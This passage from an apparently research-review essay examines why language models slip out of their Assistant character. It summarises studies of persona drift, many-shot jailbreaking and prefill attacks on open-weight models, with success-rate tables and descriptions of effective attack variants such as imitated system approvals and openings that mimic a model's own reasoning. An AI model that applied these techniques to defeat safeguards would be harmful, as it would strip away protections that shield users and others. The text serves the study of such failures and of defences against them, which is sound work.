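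When Fraile Navarro recreated the situation and sent the character description on every turn, the agent stayed Paul in all 20 sessions. When he sent it only once, 37 of 40 sessions went wrong in some way, and a single automated check-in was enough to cause this. Restoring the description brought Paul back in all ten cases. When a lively exchange with a person replaced the check-in, the agent never openly broke character in 20 further sessions, so its history could sustain the character for a while.

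But normal conversation could hide the loss. When Fraile Navarro asked the agents whom he was talking to, only one of the 18 that seemed to have recovered answered as Paul, compared with all 17 that still had the description. The surrounding software's system prompt also supplied a different identity, so this was a harder test than simply removing an instruction. Even so, for a harmless character in a fairly recent model, the instruction mattered far more than the character's past words.

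The model may return to the Assistant so easily partly because it never fully stops playing it. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma-3-4B as it played a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many features that are easier to interpret. A feature that makes the model validate the user's emotions was active in at least 99.5% of samples for every character, as it was for the Assistant. A feature linked to being an AI was active in 47% to 98.9% of samples, depending on the character. When the model narrated a story, the people in it mostly lacked the Assistant's features.

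Danilov and colleagues conclude that a role-played character is built on top of the Assistant, with an immersive state and the character's own traits added. They didn't test a villain, which might retain less of the Assistant. When faced with an emotional user, Gemma switched into the immersive state at once, while Llama-3.1-8B moved into it over several turns, so a finding about how long a character lasts in one model may not hold for another.

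### Three models and one line

None of the models Lu and colleagues tested was at the frontier when the study appeared. Only Qwen had been trained in step-by-step reasoning, and the team switched its reasoning mode off. The method requires access to a model's internals, so outsiders can't repeat it on commercial models such as Claude or ChatGPT, though their developers could. The users in the drift experiments were simulated, and real people might cause more or less drift.

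A single linear direction is a crude summary of a character. Lu and colleagues say that the Assistant probably has aspects that no linear direction captures, including some that are in the weights but don't appear in the activations. On ordinary chat answers, even the whole space of characters accounted for only 19.4% to 33.6% of the variation in activations. The rest presumably depends more on the subject and wording of the answer.

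The axis also changes with the language of the conversation. Yoo and colleagues recomputed it for Qwen 3 32B in 31 languages and compared each version with the English one. Two separate English versions had a similarity of 0.97, while other languages ranged from 0.91 for Spanish to 0.38 for Swahili. Similarity tended to be lower for languages with less text on the web. In all 30 other languages, the default Assistant fell below the threshold that Lu and colleagues had set with English text. Capping Qwen at that threshold would therefore push its ordinary Swahili or Spanish answers towards the Assistant as measured in English, as if they were drift.

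Steering depended less on language than this suggests. When Yoo and colleagues steered the model away from the Assistant, a language's own axis produced only 2.1 percentage points more harmful help than the English axis. When they steered strongly towards the Assistant, the two axes reduced harmful help by similar amounts.

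## Many-shot jailbreaking

Many-shot jailbreaking uses a prompt containing a long series of invented exchanges in which an assistant complies with harmful requests, followed by the attacker's real request. Unlike a persona prompt, it doesn't describe a character or tell the model to play one, so any character that emerges has to come from the examples. In Fraile Navarro's experiment with Paul, the character's past words mattered much less than the instruction to be Paul, but a many-shot prompt supplies only past words.

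Researchers had already tried this with a handful of examples. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) used hundreds. This had only recently become possible, because the longest context window available grew during 2023 from about 4,000 tokens, the length of a long essay, to as many as 10 million.

### From 5 examples to 256

A shot is one example question and answer. Anil and colleagues shuffled the shots, formatted them as a dialogue and sent the dialogue to the model as a single query. They tested five models from 2023: Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B. Most of the detailed results are for Claude 2.0.

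There were three kinds of task. The first used harmful requests in four categories. The second used yes-or-no questions about traits such as psychopathy, with examples that gave the malevolent answer. In the third, the examples showed users asking innocent questions about things like guitars and cooking, and the assistant replying with abuse.

For the harmful requests, a judge model sorted Claude 2.0's answers into refusals and potentially harmful replies. It agreed with human labels about 98% of the time. These are the percentages of harmful replies:

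| Shots | Violence and hate | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| 8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| 32 | 3.9 | 18.4 | 8.2 | 11.7 |
| 64 | 13.7 | 36.7 | 33.2 | 31.3 |
| 128 | 28.9 | 51.2 | 64.5 | 39.8 |
| 205 | 39.1 | 72.7 | 67.6 | 57.4 |

Anil and colleagues write that the attack fails completely with 5 shots and works consistently with 256. This describes the trend fairly, although "consistently" is somewhat too strong for violent requests. Success rates were still rising at the longest prompts, of nearly 70,000 tokens. On the personality questions, all five models gave the malevolent answer almost every time after about 128 shots.

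Eliciting insults took far fewer examples. Claude 2.0 was abusive in more than half of its answers after about 8 shots, and in more than 90% after 256. This task is the closest to a test of character, because a question about guitars contains nothing for the model to refuse. The harm comes entirely from how the speaker answers, as with many of Pour and colleagues' questions.

### A power law for harmful answers

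A success rate of zero can hide a lot. A model with a one-in-a-million chance of complying looks the same as one with a one-in-a-thousand chance, unless somebody samples thousands of answers. Anil and colleagues therefore also measured the probability that the model assigned to particular harmful answers. They expressed it as a negative log-likelihood, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability, so a lower value means a likelier answer. On average it followed a power law:

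negative log-likelihood after n shots = C·n^(−α) + K

Here n is the number of shots. C sets the starting level, and equals the value at one shot if K is zero. The exponent α determines how quickly the value falls as n increases, and K is the floor it approaches. When K is zero, the curve is a straight line on logarithmic axes, with C setting its height and α its slope.

The following numbers are illustrative and do not come from any real model. Take α = 0.5 and K = 0, and compare a model with C = 20 to one whose safety training has doubled C to 40:

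| Shots | Value if C = 20 | Probability | Value if C = 40 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 2 in a billion | 40 | practically zero |
| 16 | 5 | 0.7% | 10 | 0.005% |
| 64 | 2.5 | 8% | 5 | 0.7% |
| 256 | 1.25 | 29% | 2.5 | 8% |
| 1,024 | 0.625 | 54% | 1.25 | 29% |

In the first model, the value has fallen by three-quarters at 16 shots, but the answer is still very unlikely. So even when the curve is smooth, the attack can seem to do nothing for a while and then suddenly work.

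Doubling C cuts the probability at 256 shots from 29% to 8%, but an attacker can bring it back to 29% by using 1,024 shots. With this slope, four times as many examples cancel any doubling of C (in general, 2^(1/α) times as many). Reducing the slope would help much more. If C stayed at 20 and α fell to 0.1, the probability at 256 shots would be about 1 in 100,000, and getting it to 29% would take roughly a trillion shots. Raising the floor K to 3 would also help, because the probability could then never exceed 5%.

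Applying this formula to real attacks is complicated because it describes the probability of one particular answer. For a long set of instructions, that probability is always tiny, since the same harmful content can be worded in countless ways. The measured values for harmful requests were in the hundreds, so the illustrative numbers are closer to those for a yes-or-no question.

A more serious complication comes from *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025). As shots were added, Llama-3.1-8B assigned steadily higher likelihood to harmful answers, but the attack success rate stayed near zero at most prompt lengths. One possible reason is that likelihood is measured over the whole answer, so a model can get better at predicting the later words of a harmful reply and still be very unlikely to begin one. A falling curve is a warning that a model is learning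 from the examples, but it doesn't show when, or whether, the model will comply.

### Training against the attack

Anil and colleagues tracked both parameters while they trained models to be helpful and harmless. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate good answers, raised C but barely changed α. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores given to its own answers, had the same effect. They then trained models specifically against the attack, using prompts with up to ten shots followed by a harmless reply, and tested them with up to 30 shots. This training also raised C and barely changed α.

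The arithmetic above implies that this kind of training only increases the number of examples the attack needs. That can be enough if the examples no longer fit in the context. But developers keep lengthening contexts, and an attacker can use fewer examples by combining methods. When Anil and colleagues added another known jailbreak to every example, Claude 2.0 gave more harmful answers at every prompt length they tried. A warning placed around the prompt worked better than training, in one case cutting the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%.

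Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, got a different result from fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 4,000 examples, a mix of ordinary conversations and attacks with 8 to 65 shots that ended in a proper answer. The slope became much flatter on all four test sets and disappeared on some. At 48 shots, the original model was easy to jailbreak, but the fine-tuned model almost never failed. It also refused fewer innocent requests than the original, which suggests that it did not resist jailbreaks simply by refusing more often.

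The longer attacks used in training may explain the difference, though the model and the data also differed. Either way, the slope is less fixed than it first appeared. It is less clear whether the protection lasts. On one test set, Ackerman and Panickssery expected failures to begin at around 256 shots, or 32,000 tokens. They considered this out of reach because they took the model's context length to be 8,192 tokens, but Llama 3.1 accepts up to 128,000.

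### The same curve in harmless learning

Anil and colleagues found similar power laws when they gave the base model behind Claude 2.0 examples of harmless tasks, including trivia, logic puzzles and common-sense questions. They suggest that the jailbreak uses the same mechanism as ordinary in-context learning. If so, it will be hard to remove the jailbreak without damaging in-context learning, and a model that ignores patterns in its prompt is much less useful. However, similar curves are only modest evidence for a shared mechanism, since different processes can produce a power law.

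One such process needs no notion of a speaker. In a simplified model that Anil and colleagues analysed, an attention head (a component that gathers information from earlier text) takes the contribution v of each example and averages them:

hₙ = (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ) / n

With few examples, the average depends heavily on which ones the attacker picked. As n grows, it approaches the average over all possible examples, and the expected success rate approaches its limit with an error proportional to 1/n, a power law with an exponent of 1. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) gives a related account in which the examples shift the model's internal state much as fine-tuning would.

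Another experiment by Anil and colleagues suggests that models keep track of speakers. They replaced the user and assistant labels with unrelated words, such as the names of fruits. Over the first few exchanges, the model's activations at the new labels came to resemble those at the real ones, so the model had inferred from the dialogue alone which label marked the assistant. Changing the labels shifted C but not α, and if anything made the attack stronger.

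Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family were more vulnerable because they had a larger α and so needed fewer examples for the same effect. In the illustrative case, raising α from 0.5 to 0.6 would increase the probability at 256 shots from 29% to 49%. But the relationship between size and α may not hold for every task. On two harmless benchmarks, one of factual questions and one of school mathematics, an older family of models fitted a formula in which size affected the general level of performance but not the exponent. Today's much larger models are therefore not necessarily easier to jailbreak this way, particularly as their training has changed so much.

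### Praise, corrected refusals and topics

If the examples build up a character, it should matter what they contain. Ma, Pan and Farahmand (2025), in *PANDAS*, wanted a stronger attack, but they also tested their three changes separately, which gives some idea of what the model takes from the examples. In one version the invented user praises the assistant's answers. In another the assistant at first refuses, the user objects, and the assistant gives in. In the last, a search picks the mix of topics that works best for each type of request. The table gives the percentage of AdvBench requests that produced harmful answers from Llama-3.1-8B, which Meta released in 2024:

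| Examples | 32 shots | 64 shots | 128 shots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 31.9 | 45.0 | 41.9 |
| With praise | 46.0 | 52.1 | 47.9 |
| With corrected refusals | 40.6 | 46.9 | 45.8 |
| With chosen topics | 43.1 | 53.3 | 48.3 |
| All three | 61.4 | 74.2 | 57.7 |

Ma and colleagues counted a request as a success if any of three tries worked. For praise and corrected refusals, they also reported the best result from four placements, so the gains are probably somewhat inflated.

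Praise contains no harmful information and no new example of compliance, but it does indicate something about the relationship between the two speakers. The effect of the corrected refusals is more surprising. On a simple count of evidence, a refusal should favour the Assistant, yet success rose by nearly nine points at 32 shots. Perhaps an assistant who gives in under pressure is a better model for the next answer than one who never objected, although the gain was only two points at 64 shots. Ma and colleagues explain both effects without appealing to a character. They think the changes reinforce a pattern of following instructions, and they found that each exchange then drew more of the model's attention back to earlier ones.

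Success did not rise steadily with more examples in every model, as it had in Claude 2.0. On Llama-3.1-8B, it peaked at 64 examples in every row of the table. On GLM-4-9B, a Chinese open-weight model, it went from 1.4% with no examples to 34.2% with eight, then stayed about level up to 128. Ma and colleagues suggest that small models make poor use of very long prompts, and that Meta's safety training for long contexts may have covered attacks of certain lengths.

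### When the examples are harmless

Kim and colleagues tested how much the content of the examples matters by replacing it. They used Llama and Qwen models from 2024, contexts of up to 128,000 tokens, and 50 requests that models reliably refused when asked directly. In place of harmful exchanges they tried ordinary questions and answers, essays by the programmer Paul Graham, and *lorem ipsum*, the meaningless Latin-like text that printers use to fill a page. These are the attack success rates, in percent, for Llama-3.1-70B, which gave harmful answers about 3% of the time with no filler:

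| Filler | 2,000 tokens | 8,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions and answers | 4.0 | 2.0 | 84.8 |
| Harmless questions and answers | 89.5 | 44.5 | 33.1 |
| Meaningless questions and answers | 60.5 | 47.0 | 76.0 |
| Essays | 20.7 | 91.3 | 14.7 |
| Meaningless prose | 47.3 | 56.0 | 95.3 |

Eight polite, correct answers to innocent questions raised the success rate from about 3% to 89.5%, while eight harmful answers barely changed it. Repeating the same few harmless examples many times also worked. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the examples build up a harmful character, because on G.'s formula harmless answers should favour the Assistant and make compliance less likely.

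Kim and colleagues suggest that the examples teach a general tendency to respond, whatever the content. That could explain the harmless exchanges but not the essays, which contain no answers. They conclude more broadly that length matters most and that safety training becomes unreliable in long contexts. But several of the rates rise, fall and rise again as length increases, and nobody has a good explanation for that.

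However, every one of these filler tests also included an instruction that told the model it was an AI without restrictions. The prompt therefore already contained a character, and the filler may only have made the model more willing to play it. If so, the results show that the examples needn't supply the character, but they leave open whether a character was involved.

With a plain instruction to be helpful, even harmful examples rarely led to harmful answers until the context was almost full. At 256 shots, none of the six main models gave harmful answers more than 10% of the time. At 512 shots, which took up all 128,000 tokens, the rate jumped to 92% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 4% to 78% for Llama-3.1-70B, but it was only 4% for Qwen2.5-72B and zero for the two smaller Llama models. A failure this sudden, right at the limit of what the model can read, looks more like a breakdown than the gradual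 accumulation of evidence. No test paired the plain instruction with harmless filler of the same length, which would help tell the two apart.

Kim and colleagues also filled the same length of context with 128, 512 or 2,048 harmful examples, and Llama-3.1-70B failed at similar rates (80% to 88%) each time. They take this as evidence that length matters more than the number of examples. But the result also fits G.'s account, in which evidence accumulates with each token, so the same amount of harmful text should have about the same effect however many examples it is divided into.

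In Anil and colleagues' experiments, Claude 2.0 copied something from the content of the examples, whether we call it a character or a style of answering. Length alone can't explain the results, because a short prompt of eight insulting exchanges made the model abusive more than half the time. Merely losing the ability to refuse wouldn't explain why it insulted somebody who asked about guitars. Examples about discrimination alone also failed to make the same model comply with requests for deception, while more varied examples succeeded.

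Post-training may account for some of the difference. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, harmful examples raised the success rate and harmless ones didn't, as one would expect of a model that continues whatever it reads. In the chat version, harmful examples had less effect and harmless ones had more. Safety training may have taught newer models to treat a run of harmful exchanges as a warning sign, which would make harmless filler work better. If so, a high success rate with a long prompt is poor evidence of an established character unless the researchers also tested filler with no character in it.

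### Newer models and counting the evidence

A more recent study covers models from 2026, though with far fewer examples. Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, tested attacks using text and images on seven models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.5. With text alone, the attack success rate on GPT-5.4 rose from 10.8% with no examples to 29.2% with four and 46.9% with twelve. On Gemini 3.5, it rose from 19.3% to 37.6% and then to 50.5%.

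Those rates are much higher than Claude 2.0's at similar lengths, but the two studies aren't comparable because Zhang, Mistry and colleagues also altered the inputs to weaken the models' defences. Larger alterations raised success further. The alterations help explain why the attack often worked with no examples. The rise in success from zero to twelve examples is decent evidence that recent models still learn from harmful examples. We can't tell from it whether hundreds of unaltered examples would still work.

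Their theory is essentially G.'s formula applied to whole examples instead of tokens. A harmful mode and a safe mode replace the pirate and the Assistant. Examples of safe behaviour, such as refusals, subtract evidence for the harmful mode. In support, the researchers found that two clusters described the internal states of a Qwen model better than one, three or four. That isn't very persuasive, because they had varied the mix of examples in the prompt, so the clusters might reflect different kinds of prompt rather than two ways of behaving.

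The simple formula also fits poorly with Anil and colleagues' power law. If every example added the same amount of evidence, the negative log-likelihood would fall in a nearly straight line until the harmful mode became likely. Under a power law, most of the fall comes early. In the illustrative case with C = 20, the negative log-likelihood falls by 10 between one shot and four, but by only 1.25 between 64 and 256. Later examples must therefore add much less evidence than early ones. Zhang, Mistry and colleagues account for this with a correction for examples that repeat each other. Both they and Anil and colleagues found that varied examples work better. Kim and colleagues saw no consistent benefit from variety, possibly because they took their examples from public datasets that may have been in the models' training data.

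Adding safe examples reduced the success rate less than the theory might suggest. On GPT-5.4, the attack succeeded 29.2% of the time with four harmful examples and 28.6% with four safe ones mixed in. On Gemini 3.5, the same addition lowered the rate from 37.6% to 30.1%. At least with so few examples, an example of the Assistant behaving well doesn't cancel out a harmful one.

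## Prefilled answers in open-weight models

A prefill of a sentence or two can have the same effect as a many-shot prompt, which may need hundreds of invented exchanges before a model complies, because the model continues its answer from the prefilled words. Anyone running an open-weight model can use a prefill, since they control the model's whole input and can switch off any outside filter. Companies that keep their models on their own servers can forbid prefilling.

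### What a fixed opening changes

Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, define a prefill attack by comparison with ordinary generation. Write x for the request and y₁, y₂ and so on for the tokens of the answer. Normally the first token depends on the request alone. In a prefill attack, the caller fixes the first k tokens, ŷ₁ … ŷₖ, and the first token that the model chooses for itself comes from

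P(yₖ₊₁ | x, ŷ₁ … ŷₖ)

A prefilled answer makes the model continue from text it would rarely have produced on its own, while the request and the weights stay the same.

The ordinary rule for combining probabilities shows why this can matter so much:

P(opening, then harmful answer | x) = P(opening | x) × P(harmful answer | x, opening)

Prefilling sets the first factor on the right, the probability that the model agrees, to 1. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model agrees to a harmful request once in 10,000 tries and helps 90% of the time after agreeing. It then gives a harmful answer about once in 11,000 tries in normal use, but 90% of the time when the agreement is prefilled. Further training that made agreement a hundred times rarer would make harmful answers a hundred times rarer in normal use but leave the prefilled rate at 90%.

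Struppek and colleagues think much safety training has roughly this weakness, because it teaches models to put a high probability on refusal immediately after a harmful request. Researchers call this shallow safety alignment.

*Sockpuppetting* (Dotsinski and Eustratiadis, 2026) instead attributes the effect to self-consistency, the tendency of an answer to continue as it began. Neither account mentions a character, but both are compatible with an explanation that does. On G.'s formula, a prefill adds evidence for a speaker who complies, and it also fills the place where the Assistant would normally begin to refuse.

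If the model gives special weight to words in its own turn, the same text should work better there than elsewhere. *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Output Prefix Jailbreaks* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that a simple, readable snippet was particularly effective at the start of the output. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis got a less clear result with strings found by computer search. On Llama-3.1-8B, their best string in the assistant's turn beat the best one in the user's turn by up to 64 percentage points, but the two searches had targeted differently worded agreements. When both targeted the same wording, the advantage nearly disappeared on Llama and Gemma and remained clear only on Qwen. Position may therefore matter less than it first seems, at least for strings found by search.

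### 23 strategies on 50 models

Struppek and colleagues at the non-profit FAR.AI ran the largest study of prefilling so far, covering 50 open-weight models from six developers. Their main tests used ClearHarm, a set of 179 unambiguously harmful requests, mostly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. This avoids a problem with Pour and colleagues' persona experiments, where many of the questions were harmless in themselves.

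The team devised 23 strategies for opening an answer and made five variants of each, giving 115 prefills for each request. Two judge models then graded the answers without access to the prefills. One rated each answer from 0 to 5 for how much it would help someone do harm, and the other labelled it harmful or not. An answer counted as a success only if the first judge rated it at least 4 and the second labelled it harmful.

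The study reports two success rates. The best-strategy rate is the share of requests on which a model's single most effective strategy worked at least once in five tries. The any-strategy rate is the share on which at least one of the 115 prefills worked. For comparison, the team also put each bare request to the model 115 times and scored the answers in the same two ways. These are the results, in percent, for six large models that were recent in early 2026:

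| Model | Bare request, 5 tries | Best strategy, 5 tries | Bare request, 115 tries | Any strategy, 115 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 53.6 | 96.1 | 83.2 | 99.4 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 7.8 | 91.6 | 8.9 | 100.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, reasoning left empty | 14.5 | 90.5 | 29.6 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3-Next Instruct | 5.6 | 87.2 | 7.3 | 97.2 |
| GLM-4.7 | 15.6 | 73.7 | 16.2 | 96.1 |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 0.6 | 32.4 | 0.6 | 75.4 |

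On five of the six, one strategy worked on 74% to 96% of requests, and an attacker who could try every strategy nearly always succeeded. Kimi-K2-Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, almost never gave a harmful answer to a request without a prefill, even in 115 tries, but with prefills it gave one for every request in the set. Success rates were mostly a little lower on a second, broader set of 313 requests.

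The matched comparison is the most useful part of the design, because a weak model can give a harmful answer within 115 tries even without a prefill. Llama-3.1-8B did so for 93.3% of the bare requests, so the 98.3% it reached with prefills is only a small increase. Five tries give a fairer comparison, and the best prefill raised the model's rate from 67.0% to 93.3%. Thirteen of the 50 models are base models, which have had no safety training to overcome. Their high rates are relevant to a survey of what people can download, but they don't show whether a prefill can displace the Assistant.

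Larger models were generally no safer against prefilled answers. In Meta's Llama 3 chat models, greater size helped a model refuse a harmful request but not stop an answer that had already been started for it. Within five tries at each request without a prefill, the model with 1 billion parameters gave harmful answers to 64.2% of requests and the one with 405 billion to 23.5%. With the most effective prefill, the rates were 87.2% and 91.1%.

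Other families show less consistent patterns. In one series of Qwen reasoning models, the any-strategy rate rose with size, from 69.8% at 4 billion weights to 84.4% at 235 billion. In an earlier series, the best-strategy rate fell from 81.6% for the smallest model to 55.3% for the 14-billion-weight model, then returned to 81.6% at 32 billion. Struppek and colleagues suspect that training and architecture matter more than size, which seems likely, though their comparison can't separate the two.

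### Agreement, topic and permission

Success rates varied widely between strategies. Averaged over the six large models, a general agreement to help worked on 19.6% of requests, and an agreement that named the topic worked on 47.1%. The most successful opening imitated a system message approving the request and worked on 73.7%. Citing an invented academic source worked on 67.5%, and simply beginning the instructions worked on 67.3%.

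A prefill that only expresses general agreement is weak evidence about which character is speaking, because the Assistant begins many harmless answers that way. The model can also still continue with something safe, which is harder if the prefill names the topic.

More surprisingly, beginning the instructions worked 20 points better than agreeing to give them. If the attack depended mainly on establishing a willing speaker, an explicit statement of willingness should work at least as well as a bare first line in no particular voice. This suggests that commitment to the content of the answer matters more than stated willingness to give it.

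The imitation system message is harder to classify. In the example that Struppek and colleagues print, it ends with an agreement that names the topic, so the approval seems to have added about 27 points beyond the effect of the agreement alone. But the approval gives permission, which a model could accept while continuing as an Assistant who believes that the rules allow an answer, with no new character involved.

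Some of the 23 strategies introduced a character. One gave the speaker an expert's identity, and another passed the request between invented officials. Neither was among the top three, so neither averaged more than 67.3%. One of the three weakest strategies was an opening that claimed a legitimate purpose for the request. This seems odd because the persona prompts owed much of their success to a respectable purpose. However, the printed example only explains the purpose and doesn't start to answer, so it leaves open whether the model will comply.

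I wouldn't put much weight on any one of these gaps, because the openings also differ in length and wording, and which ones work varies by model. But the gaps are all in the same direction, so I give them some weight together.

Dotsinski and Eustratiadis found that on Qwen3-8B, a standard opening that agreed to the request and named its topic succeeded on 61% of requests, and a trivial change to its formatting raised that to 98%. The same change made little difference on Llama-3.1-8B or Gemma-7B. Formatting carries almost no information about the speaker's character, so a gap of 20 or 30 points between two openings needn't reflect a difference in character.

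In three models, suppressing refusal without a prefilled opening or a character produced about as many harmful answers as prefilling did, which bears on whether a prefill does more than remove a refusal. Struppek and colleagues gave the bare requests to versions of the models whose weights other people had edited to suppress refusal. With five tries, these versions gave harmful answers to 78.2% of requests (Qwen3-Next Thinking), 91.6% (Qwen3-Next Instruct) and 98.3% (GPT-OSS-120B), close to the any-strategy rates for the unedited models.

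The quality of the answers differed, though. When GPT-5.2 compared the best answers from each method, it preferred the prefilled answers in 86.9% of cases for GPT-OSS, but the edited model's answers in 85.8% and 92.2% of cases for the two Qwen models. The prefilled answers had an advantage because they were chosen from a much larger pool. Qwen3-Next seems to give weaker answers than it could even after a prefill gets it to comply, which would be surprising if an eager new character had taken over.

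### Harmful reasoning followed by a refusal

Many recent models write out their reasoning before a final answer, and a prefill can go at the start of either. With DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.7, Kimi-K2-Thinking and the Qwen3 reasoning models, Struppek and colleagues mostly placed it in the reasoning. Successful attacks typically produced harmful material there, often as orderly steps or working code, and the model then often refused in its final answer.

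The team counts these cases as successes. That is sensible for measuring danger, since anyone running an open-weight model can read its reasoning. But the count obscures how far an opening controls what follows. The prefill produced pages of compliant reasoning, yet the Assistant returned in the same response, as soon as the reasoning ended and the answer began.

The published rates don't separate harmful reasoning from harmful final answers, but the results for bare requests show roughly how much this matters. Qwen3-32B gave harmful output on 65.9% of these requests within 115 tries when it reasoned first, and on 8.9% when it skipped the reasoning. For DeepSeek-R1, the figures were 83.2% and 14.0%. Either reasoning makes these models' final answers far more harmful or, more probably, most of the harm was in the reasoning. If so, DeepSeek-R1's poor result in the table partly reflects what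 it writes before it answers.

By contrast, prefills in the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-OSS worked on only 25% of requests, even with all 115 available. The model usually explained briefly why it couldn't help, then refused. When the reasoning stage was empty and the prefill opened the final answer, the any-strategy rate was at least 99% for both sizes of the model. An empty reasoning stage without any prefill raised the attack success rate on the larger model from 0.6% to 29.6%.

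In GPT-OSS, the Assistant seems to regain control while the model reasons, and much of the model's resistance depends on having the chance to reason. In DeepSeek-R1 and the Qwen3 models, the Assistant instead loses control during reasoning. Whether reasoning protects a model evidently depends on what the model has learned to do at that stage. GPT-OSS normally begins with a short check of whether the request is safe.

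That check can also be a weakness. Struppek and colleagues wrote an opening that imitated GPT-OSS's own style of reasoning, and it succeeded on 92.2% of requests with the reasoning stage in use. A similar opening for Qwen3-Next Thinking reached 54.8%, compared with 32.4% for the best general strategy. These results are hard to explain with a simple account based on seeded characters, because the most effective opening against a resistant model imitated the model itself rather than a villain, an expert or anyone else.

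Skipping the reasoning usually left the attacker with a less capable model. On a mathematics benchmark where GPT-OSS-120B normally scores 96.2%, almost all the general strategies lowered its score by 10 to 54 points when the reasoning stage was empty. The tailored opening lowered it by only 4.8 points. Struppek and colleagues point out that many harmful requests need factual knowledge more than reasoning, so a weakened model may still be dangerous. However, they tested mostly general requests and no specialised technical problems.

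### Two judges who disagree

Requiring both judges to agree makes the headline rates conservative, but it also makes the rates for reasoning models sensitive to disagreement between the judges. For Qwen3-Next Thinking, the best-strategy rate was 87.7% according to one judge and 97.2% according to the other, but 32.4% when both had to flag the same answer. For Qwen3-Next Instruct, which doesn't reason first, the corresponding rates were 88.8%, 99.4% and 87.2%. Much of the reasoning model's apparent robustness therefore comes from disagreement between the judges. They may differ over answers that combine harmful reasoning with a refusal, though the study doesn't test this.

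The 25% for GPT-OSS has the same problem, since the two judges separately gave 40.2% and 84.4%. The higher figure is hard to believe because that judge also found harmful answers to 46.9% of the bare requests, compared with 7.8% for the other judge. It probably flags some text that merely discusses a forbidden subject. The strict rule looks like the better choice here, but the true rate could be well above 25%.

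Struppek and colleagues read a sample of answers themselves and found a small number of errors in both directions, which they don't think affect the overall trends. They didn't check whether the instructions would work, but they expect most of them to be largely correct because the same models are usually accurate on harmless questions.

Even a perfectly accurate evaluation of finished answers doesn't show how the model produced them. *Beyond Attack Success Rate Temporal Logit Observability for LLM Safety Failures* tracks the scores that a model gives to possible next tokens as it writes. Across four models and three kinds of jailbreak, attacks with nearly identical success rates produced clearly different score patterns over time. A simple rule that stopped generation early based on these scores cut successful jailbreaks by more than half, with no false alarms on plain harmless questions.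 However, the user of an open-weight model could remove such a rule.

### Turning back after agreeing

A model given a prefilled opening may still refuse before the end of its answer. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis tested three small models on 100 AdvBench requests, counting a success if any of three simple openings worked. The success rates were 22% for Gemma-7B, 90% for Llama-3.1-8B and 99% for Qwen3-8B. All three models had refused more than 93% of the requests when asked directly. Qwen3-8B had the highest refusal rate for direct requests but was also the most vulnerable to prefills, so a model's refusal rate is a poor guide to how it will handle a prefill.

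Gemma often continued the prefilled opening for a few words and then refused, sometimes without a transition. The other two models did this as well, Qwen least often. Gemma-7B is the oldest of the three, so resistance to prefilling hasn't simply improved with each generation. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis have no firm explanation, but they suggest that models may reject openings unlike their usual style. They note that none of the three naturally begins an answer with the stock phrase of agreement that researchers tend to use.

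Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, give some reason to doubt that style is the main cause. They asked models harmless questions on which each had a stable preference, then inserted answers that contradicted it. When asked, Claude Opus 4.5 identified between 9% and 35% of these insertions as foreign, with no false positives. Models often returned to their usual preference without mentioning the insertion. An unfamiliar style mainly affected whether a model noticed the insertion, while a conflict with its preferences mainly affected whether it returned to them.

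If the same is true of harmful requests, Gemma may refuse partway through because of the answer's content, whether or not it recognises that somebody else began the answer. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* similarly warns that a model which refuses to continue a harmful passage may only be reacting to the harm. In either case, the refusal comes after the prefilled agreement, when a model with shallow safety training would already have lost its chance to refuse.

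## Bringing back refusal partway through an answer

Gemma-7B often refused a few words after a prefilled agreement, but most models carry on answering. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) attributes this to safety training changing little beyond the start of an answer. Qi and colleagues also showed that a different kind of training largely fixes the problem, at least for short prefills. Later researchers got models to refuse after thousands of harmful tokens without retraining them, which is more directly relevant to how strongly such text makes a model continue.

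### A difference in the first few tokens

Qi and colleagues compared the chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with the base models behind them. They took 330 harmful requests and had a jailbroken GPT-3.5 answer each one. They then ran these answers through both versions and measured how differently the two predicted each next token. Their measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is at position k

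Dₖ = Σᵥ P_chat(v | x, h₍<ₖ₎) · log [P_chat(v | x, h₍<ₖ₎) / P_base(v | x, h₍<ₖ₎)]

Here x is the request, h₍<ₖ₎ is the harmful answer up to that point, and the sum covers every possible next token v. If the two versions make identical predictions, D is zero. D was large for the first few tokens and much smaller after that, so once a harmful answer is under way, the chat model continues it much as the base model would.

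The team also tried the opposite of a prefill attack, starting base models' answers with a stock refusal. Depending on the refusal's wording, this cut the rate of harmful answers from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4% for Llama-2-7B, and from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1% for Gemma-7B. Models learn in pre-training that text beginning with a refusal rarely goes on to give instructions, so safety training only has to teach them to start refusing.

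Safety training gives a model few chances to learn to refuse partway through an answer. People who write example answers don't write ones that begin harmfully and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal never gets a penalty for what it would have written after a different opening.

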